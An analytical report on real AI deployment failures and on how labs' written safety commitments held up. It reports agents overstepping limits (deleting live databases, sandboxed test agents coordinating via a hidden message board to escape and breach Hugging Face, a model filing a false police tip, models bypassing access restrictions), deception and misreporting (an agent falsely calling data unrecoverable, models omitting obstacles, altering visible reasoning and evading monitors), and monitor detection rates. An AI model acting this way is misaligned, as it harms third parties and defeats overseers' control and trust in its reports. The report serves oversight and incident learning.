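Several AI companies have published dated accounts of failures in systems already in use. Five questions make these accounts easier to compare: whether anyone foresaw the failure, whether a written trigger covered it, how long it took to detect, how long it took to stop, and what nobody could undo. The cases below involve a chatbot, two kinds of coding agent, and two laboratory tests in which AI models acted on other people's computers.

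### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) for some time, but none of the tests before launch measured it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

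The trial with a small group of users was a kind of staged release, but it didn't help. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so the fault probably made the new version score better. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks contributed to the problem. Comparing an old version with a new one can't catch a fault that improves the score used to compare them. The refund agent would also pass if the shop judged it by customer satisfaction, because customers like getting refunds they aren't owed.

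OpenAI completed the release on Friday. By Sunday, it could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, which is fairly quick for a company that doesn't mention any written rollback trigger. Making a partial repair before the slower rollback was sensible.

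OpenAI couldn't undo the conversations people had already had with the updated model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but the company hasn't said how many of them used the update or what they did on its advice. If all of them had used it and one in 100,000 had made a decision they regretted, that would be 5,000 people, and OpenAI would struggle to find most of them.

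Afterwards OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. That promise will be harder to keep than a numerical rule, because almost every release probably feels slightly off to somebody. One workable version would delay a launch by a week if three of ten testers separately reported the same unease, to give staff time to design a test for it.

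### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make the agent faster | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
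| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic partly foresaw the effect of reducing the agent's reasoning. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and it judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users soon complained. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually reversed the change. This is hard to call escalation of commitment, because trying a small fix first is often reasonable. Still, a rule written on 4 March could have forced the decision sooner, for example by requiring a return to the old default if complaints about quality rose by half within two weeks.

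The bug, by contrast, was not a deliberate choice. Human and automated code reviews missed it, as did several kinds of test and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product. It appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

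Anthropic had tested the instruction to write shorter answers internally for several weeks and seen no sign of harm. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction immediately. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to these instructions, which would probably have caught this problem.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a change lowers an agent's task completion rate from 50% to 47%, a standard statistical comparison needs roughly 4,400 tasks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Complaints are a much cruder measure. Anthropic began looking into them in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. The changes also reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, uneven decline.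 This is the "silent decline" that the shop's team imagined in its pre-mortem. Releasing each change gradually, with a comparison group, would have made the changes easier to tell apart.

Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's allowances too fast, and on 23 April it reset the usage limits for all subscribers. This compensating action was quick and easy, but it couldn't recover the hours users had spent on poor answers or find mistakes already in their software.

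### Databases deleted in seconds

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent working on a routine task deleted the entire database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS had nine seconds to act, whereas the owners of GPT-4o and Claude Code had days or weeks. The outage lasted 30 hours, during which rental firms couldn't see their bookings or customer records. PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

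The agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, so somebody had foreseen the risk. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent afterwards listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login details. That explanation may not be accurate, since a model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not it is the real one. The agent's permissions matter more than its explanation, because a login without the power to delete the database would have prevented the deletion when the written rule did not.

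OpenAI's fastest way to stop its own research work can take 35 seconds, nearly four times as long as this deletion. A trigger based on data loss would therefore have come too late, however quickly somebody responded. For actions like this, the trigger has to be the attempt to run the command. The database could refuse the command and alert an engineer, or hold it for a day, as the shop might hold large refunds.

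In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no more changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Once this was public, a team holding a pre-mortem for a coding agent had good reason to put the loss of live data near the top of its list of risks, and to rehearse the recovery without relying on the agent's advice.

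### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks before agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking tests of hacking skill inside sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report give the dates:

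| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and there was forbidden internet access | Work continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared server | They took the server offline and repaired it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
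| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI built the sandboxes because it had foreseen that a model might try to get online, but it hadn't expected agents in separate tests to work together. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen it in May and June.

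OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. A hacking test produces suspicious activity even when nothing is wrong, so they may have thought that tracing the alert to a test explained it. A single-event trigger would have left less room for that judgement. For example, OpenAI could have adopted a rule that any unauthorised internet access by a model under test stops the run until the head of security approves a restart. That rule would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. It might still have failed, because the team that noticed the activity would have had to report it, and the company might have restarted the test too soon.

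It restarted the tests too soon in July. Responders had closed the routes they knew about, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. A restart condition that required outside testers to look for other routes might have prevented this.

The final stop was also slow. Between the alert on 19 July and the first action to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI blocked the test completely the next day. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the type of model mainly responsible, but it later found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. In the September incident, a training run continued for two and a half hours after an alert, which suggests that OpenAI still hadn't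 fully solved the problem.

Some of the harm was permanent. The agents downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code and copied some private data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into an account on another service and systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. It is now adding rules about which behaviour staff must report, which teams respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. These additions suggest that the old plan was vague on these points, which mattered in May and June.

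OpenAI says its present monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on these tests. The claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, and the next failure may look different. An earlier alert also does nothing by itself, as the one on 27 June had already shown.

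Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The decisions in May, in June and after the outage fall outside that week, so the evidence for them is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI probably didn't invent decisions that embarrass it, but it may well have left things out, including what the people involved were thinking.

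### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of the pages had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

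Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude submitted it, and Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the police as calling the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had gone no further than the website's records, where the police found it marked as spam. The spam label, not Anthropic's safeguards, kept the tip from affecting the investigation.

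Anthropic had considered what might go wrong and instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, and "destructive" is open to interpretation. Like a pre-mortem, a list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers imagined. It would have been safer to let the model read pages on strangers' websites but block everything it tried to send, except for a few approved forms.

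The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models running commands on a server they should have left alone and bypassing restrictions on data that required payment or a special key. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and much less serious than those of the security incidents it reported in July and September. In most cases, a model that couldn't finish its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so better instructions about forms would fix only a small part of the problem.

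Anthropic found the tip too late to stop anything, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations to prevent a repeat, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This restart condition is broad, but it should set a number for "reliably". For example, if staff staged 60 such actions and the monitors caught every one, the rule of three would put the monitors' miss rate below about 5%.

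### The survey behind the 74% figure

A handful of cases can't show how often companies withdraw agents. In an often-quoted 2026 survey, 74% of enterprises said they had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent. Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses, commissioned the survey.

The survey asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the answers:

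| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of a leak of personal or other data | 30.7% |
| Yes, because of a false statement by the agent or a risk to the brand | 20.8% |
| Yes, because the company couldn't trace what the agent had done | 16.8% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3.0% |

Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes the sample as 2,527 senior staff at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in ten countries and six industries. An outside panel company recruited them early in 2026. The survey excluded organisations that neither used nor planned to use AI in customer communications.

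The 74% rollback figure covers only organisations that had already put an agent into use. *Sinch survey finds 74% of firms rolled back AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 62% of the sample had live agents. If those were the organisations that answered the rollback question, about 46% of the whole sample had withdrawn an agent.

Asking whether a company has "ever" withdrawn an agent also raises the figure. Suppose a company has used 20 agents, each with an independent 5% chance of being withdrawn. The company has a 64% chance of answering yes, even though, on average, 19 of the 20 agents are never withdrawn. A yes also doesn't always mean that a customer suffered. A company might withdraw an agent because it can't trace the agent's decisions, before anything has gone wrong.

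Among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature, 81% reported a rollback. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which catches failures that others miss. That is plausible, and it would mean a rollback is sometimes a good sign. But these organisations may also have more agents, or may have built their safeguards after a bad experience. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it relies on respondents' ratings of their own safeguards.

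Sinch says it didn't recruit the respondents or direct the findings, but it is a communications provider and has an interest in the subject. Its press release, *74% of enterprises have rolled back live AI customer communications agents* (2026), also reports that 86% of organisations have evaluated or are considering new communications providers.

The survey is reasonable evidence that many large companies have withdrawn an agent, so the shop should expect to need its response plan. It doesn't show that three-quarters of agents fail. The published results also don't include how long the rollbacks took, how much harm came before them, or whether anyone had written a rollback trigger in advance.

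### Failures that triggers caught early

Companies have little reason to write publicly about an agent they withdrew on its first afternoon, before customers noticed. Stripe's 1,100 automatic rollbacks in 2022 appeared in a letter only as a total, with no description of any of them. Public cases are therefore mostly ones where detecting the problem or stopping the system went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often rollback triggers work.

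Public failures alone can't show whether written rollback triggers work if the faults they catch early go unreported. Suppose 100 agents develop serious faults, 50 of those agents have written triggers, and the triggers catch 40 of the 50 faults (80%) before anyone outside hears about them. The public sees the remaining 60 failures, ten in agents with triggers and 50 in agents without. The public record would be the same if only 60 agents had developed faults, ten of them with triggers, and the triggers had caught none.

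The cases here have the same problem. None of the companies is known to have had a written trigger that covered its failure, but that doesn't prove a trigger would have helped, because many agents that never caused trouble probably had none either. Some of these companies may also have had unpublished internal rules.

### The cases side by side

In the three longest cases, the companies took far longer to decide to act than to carry out the decision, so a faster kill switch would have made little difference. Claude Code's users needed tests that could detect a small decline in quality, and Hugging Face needed somebody at OpenAI to treat the sightings in May as a reason to stop. The deletion at PocketOS happened too quickly for anyone to stop it, so only a limit on the agent's permissions, or a delay before the deletion took effect, would have helped.

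| Case | Foreseen? | Written trigger? | Time to detect | Time to stop | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, but OpenAI had no test for it | None reported | About three days from the start of the release | Hours for a partial repair, up to two days for the full rollback | Advice that users had already followed |
| Claude Code changes | Partly | None reported | 4 to 34 days, including the repair | Not reported separately | Users' lost time |
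| PocketOS deletion | Yes, the agent had a rule against it | None known | Not reported | No chance to stop it, since the deletion took nine seconds | A 30-hour outage |
| Hugging Face attack | Internet access yes, cooperation between agents no | None reported | First sightings in late May, about eight weeks before the alert that led to a stop | Five and a half hours to the first action, ten days to the last | Copied code and private data |
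| False police tip | Partly, but the instructions left out forms | None known | 72 days | Nothing left to stop | The police had already received the tip |

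## How written commitments fared under commercial pressure

Most companies whose AI systems failed in use had no known written rule that covered the failure. Some organisations did have a rule in writing at a time when stopping was expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI both did, and so did NASA when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Four questions make their decisions easier to compare:

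| Episode | Was the rule written beforehand? | Was its condition met? | Was the stated action taken? | Was the rule changed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Yes | Not by Anthropic's account | No | Yes, in February 2026 |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Probably | Partly | No, OpenAI began rewriting it afterwards |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Apparently, but OpenAI hasn't published it | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Yes | Not known |
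| NASA launches Challenger, January 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | NASA waived it for one flight after another |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if they were about to reach a more dangerous level and it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces what happened to that promise.

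Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The exception appeared in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

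On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without the promise to pause. The company promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did. It moved several harder measures, including security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

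Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and lower them only if competitors fell short. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both followed the old policy, they would keep strong safeguards until one fell short, whereas under the new policy each could wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first.

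### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence that it could take to governments and competitors, but its tests were too ambiguous. It had also hoped that governments would see the dangers and help by the time the most demanding safeguards were due. Instead, Anthropic wrote, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level.

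Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND on a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. RAND found the standard "currently not possible" and expected it to need help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it had such security might have to pause for years. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued.

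The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. The company could have avoided this incentive by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would undermine the policy's purpose.

Revenue is not among these reasons. But a company that falls behind loses customers as well as influence over safety, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

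Anthropic changed the rule before it had to pause, which is better than changing it when a pause is due, but it could see that one of its thresholds was getting close. That same month, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate the work of a junior researcher. Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops both the threshold and that commitment. Similarly, if the shop manager replaced the five-refund rule after the clerk had found four wrong refunds, she wouldn't have broken the rule but would no longer have to follow it.

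Anthropic had found its ASL-3 safeguards affordable, and before it had to do anything much more expensive, it dropped the promise to pause. This history suggests at most that a written threshold can make a company spend moderately on safety, not that it can make the company give up its market position.

### A broken promise or an honest revision

Critics complained that Anthropic had made its promise seem more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it, and they understand why some people now trust its other commitments less. Karnofsky, who wrote about if-then commitments in 2024 and led the 2026 revision, says the biggest change in the new version is the move away from an "implied" promise to pause. Others argue that the original promise was stronger than "implied" suggests.

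Dropping the commitment to pause also removed a useful signal. If Anthropic had stopped work at its own expense, governments and competitors would have had good reason to believe that it took the danger seriously. Under the new policy, it could publicly report that the risk is unacceptably high and still release the model. Such a report would probably attract much less attention than a pause.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to see it more favourably. They think the company had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because it is "better to be honest about constraints"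 than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

This is a good argument against a promise that nobody means to keep. But Williams and Freund also say that the promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A promise can have that effect even if the company would probably break it eventually.

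Anthropic could also have chosen something between an open-ended pause and no pause, such as a promise to stop for up to 60 days while it looked for a solution. The time limit would have restricted how far a competitor could get ahead. Williams and Freund suggest less burdensome commitments, such as a minimum number of staff working on the safety goals or board approval before the release of especially capable models. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

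They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework has an exception like the one in Anthropic's footnote. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for this:

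- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its requirements.
- It must judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The main argument for such a clause is that safeguards against misuse do less good when people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a lab's filters stop 90 of every 100 people who try to use its model for an attack. If a rival releases an equally capable model without filters, most of those 90 can switch to it. The filters might then prevent only ten attacks, although they cost as much as before and still block some legitimate customers. The clause also requires OpenAI to announce the change, whereas a company without one might quietly interpret its rules more loosely.

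The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, Fortune (2025) reported. Critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

If every lab has such a clause, the least careful lab can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's fourth condition does little to prevent this. If a rival's filters stop 50% of attacks, OpenAI could let its own fall from 90% to 55% and still be more protective. The third condition should prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met all four, and it would have to do so just as the rival's new model was attracting OpenAI's customers.

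The argument for the clause is also much weaker when the danger comes from the AI system itself. A rival's failure to contain its agents doesn't make OpenAI's agents any less likely to break into somebody's servers, so relaxing OpenAI's own containment would add to the danger.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if the cost is comparable and Anthropic has strong evidence that they are more effective. Competition could then raise standards across the industry, although Anthropic could still refuse by arguing that the cost is not "comparable".

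### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to slow down in August 2026. Its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion. Some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed, according to reports cited by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

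On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI didn't invoke its competitor clause, although its main rival wasn't slowing down.

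OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, the July attack on Hugging Face and the evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. The dates suggest that the attack mattered more at first. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it must have begun by about the 4th, but OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra might be Critical until the 6th or 7th. Early evidence about Astra may have contributed, but the Critical threshold didn't yet formally apply.

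The pause also went further than the framework required. The rule for Critical models could justify halting work on Astra, but OpenAI paused training on its other latest models too. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said some of the new protections went beyond the framework.

OpenAI's public explanations put less weight on the attack. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said no single event had been decisive and that several research findings had shown varying degrees of misalignment. A company would naturally rather say it was following a plan than that an accident had forced it to stop. Some sceptics suspected OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for disappointing training results. Their suspicion is hard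 to disprove from outside, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI also spent so much on security and monitoring.

Most likely, the attack started the slowdown and the written threshold then led to stricter controls on Astra. OpenAI's managers used their judgement to decide which other work to stop and for how long, as no published rule specified two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

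OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the pause, though it says the stronger security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was about $74 million a day, so even the higher figure equals about five hours of revenue.

The delay to future models probably cost more. OpenAI's revenue had risen by about $1 billion from one quarter to the next. If the pause had set all of that growth back by two weeks, the company would have lost about $150 million in a quarter, or roughly 2% of its revenue. This rough estimate leaves out customers who might have moved to Anthropic for good. Altman said that a new model was still due soon but that the pause would affect later releases.

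OpenAI released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to businesses first, on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That was less than four weeks after OpenAI had said the model might be Critical. OpenAI had also restarted a large training run in late August, about three weeks before the September internet escape. OpenAI's October post *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that its red-teaming agents found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. OpenAI therefore probably restarted the run too early, even though the pause had been expensive.

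### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. That ability also seems to have caused the trouble. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

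*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar." That phrase suggests that OpenAI had some standard in mind before the tests. But OpenAI hasn't published the standard or the model's score, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed a fixed rule or its managers decided after seeing the results.

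The capability thresholds don't explain this decision, because OpenAI had already released a Critical model that month. The recent incidents probably had more influence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also gone far beyond their task, and the second internet escape had happened eight days before the announcement. OpenAI was under public scrutiny too, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Still, Beaumont reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns, so OpenAI seems to have listened to its staff's objections.

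The decision left OpenAI without a better product for a short time. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 21 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than they would have for GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects.

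It is unclear how much safer the replacement is. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety report OpenAI published with the release. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not with the version OpenAI rejected.

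GPT-6 Astra is not a very reassuring standard. When the model came out, the newsletter Transformer noted that it was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. If a company asks only whether each model is about as safe as the last, small declines can add up. A model that is 5% worse than its predecessor may seem acceptable, but after ten such steps the latest model would be 63% worse than the first. A fixed standard would prevent this, as long as the company didn't keep granting exceptions.

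### The Challenger launch

NASA had a rule that should have stopped Challenger from flying, but it kept granting exceptions to it. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint, but they didn't work properly in the cold.

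NASA had known about damage to these rings for years. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that one ring in a similar joint had failed and that gas had damaged its backup. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

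NASA had completed 24 shuttle flights without losing a crew, and each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify. But that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because by the rule of three it is consistent with a chance of disaster as high as about 12% per flight.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly if the joints were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. The forecast was far below that. Mulloy objected that they were proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. Thiokol's managers talked privately and reversed the advice, against their engineers' views. The Commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer."

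Mulloy's objection shows how a list of written criteria can work against safety. Because no criterion covered the temperature of the joints, he could treat the engineers' warning as a late change to the rules. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally those who wanted to fly had to prove it was safe. The shop would face the same problem if its product manager argued that the refund agent should stay on because no trigger had fired. For this reason, the manager on duty may also stop the agent for reasons that aren't on the list.

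The Commission also described schedule pressure at NASA. The agency was trying to build up to 24 flights a year but had flown only nine in 1985. It had presented the shuttle as a regular and economical way to reach space, and each delay made that claim harder to believe.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers had gradually come to see damaged O-rings as normal and followed NASA's procedures in accepting the damage. She doubts that they knowingly took a dangerous risk to keep to the schedule. If she is right, an organisation can weaken a safety limit over time without anyone intending to break it, and routine waivers would be dangerous even in a company whose managers are honest and careful.

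Anthropic announced its change and gave its reasons, so critics could respond before any harm occurred, whereas NASA's waivers did not reach even the people who approved the launch. OpenAI's competitor clause would at least require a public announcement. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is also public, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has ever waived its bar for another model.

### Stopping before release and after it

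OpenAI's pause and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra both came before customers had access to the models involved. Forlini reports that work on products for customers continued during the August pause. No customer had to rebuild an application or find another supplier. OpenAI lost future sales but kept existing ones.

Companies have withdrawn products that people were using. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update within about five days, and in the Sinch survey most organisations with live agents had withdrawn at least one. But ChatGPT's users could go back to the previous GPT-4o, and many businesses could presumably return an agent's work to their staff. No leading lab in the cases here took a whole model away from paying customers because of a written capability threshold.

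That doesn't prove that withdrawal is harder. Labs do much of their safety testing before release, so they are more likely to find a reason to stop then, and their written rules mostly cover that stage. But the costs are a reason to think withdrawal is harder. Suppose a model would earn $10 million a day. If a lab holds it back for two weeks, the lab gives up $140 million, or less if customers pay for an older model in the meantime. If the lab withdraws the model after release, it loses the same income, may owe refunds, and could permanently lose customers who move their work to a competitor.

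Stopping before release has therefore probably been easier than withdrawing a model afterward, especially for a company with an older model to sell. OpenAI now sells models that it classifies as Critical for hacking, on the condition that their safeguards work. If those safeguards failed, OpenAI would face the harder decision of whether to withdraw the models or let customers keep using them while it fixed the safeguards.

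## Ways to make a commitment hard to abandon

Anthropic needed no outsider's permission to drop its promise to pause, and NASA needed none to waive its launch constraint six times in a row. Several devices can make such a rule harder to drop. Weaker ones leave the company free to change its mind, while stronger ones require an outsider's agreement or let an outsider punish the company for dropping the rule. Stronger devices cost more and do more damage when the rule is bad.

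### Automatic execution

Software that stops an agent as soon as a trigger is met gives the manager no chance to hesitate. Stripe's automatic rollbacks work this way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove staff from its 30-minute rule. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the logins an agent needs. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a company's entire account.

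An automatic stop works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten tests, and only eight were caught every time.

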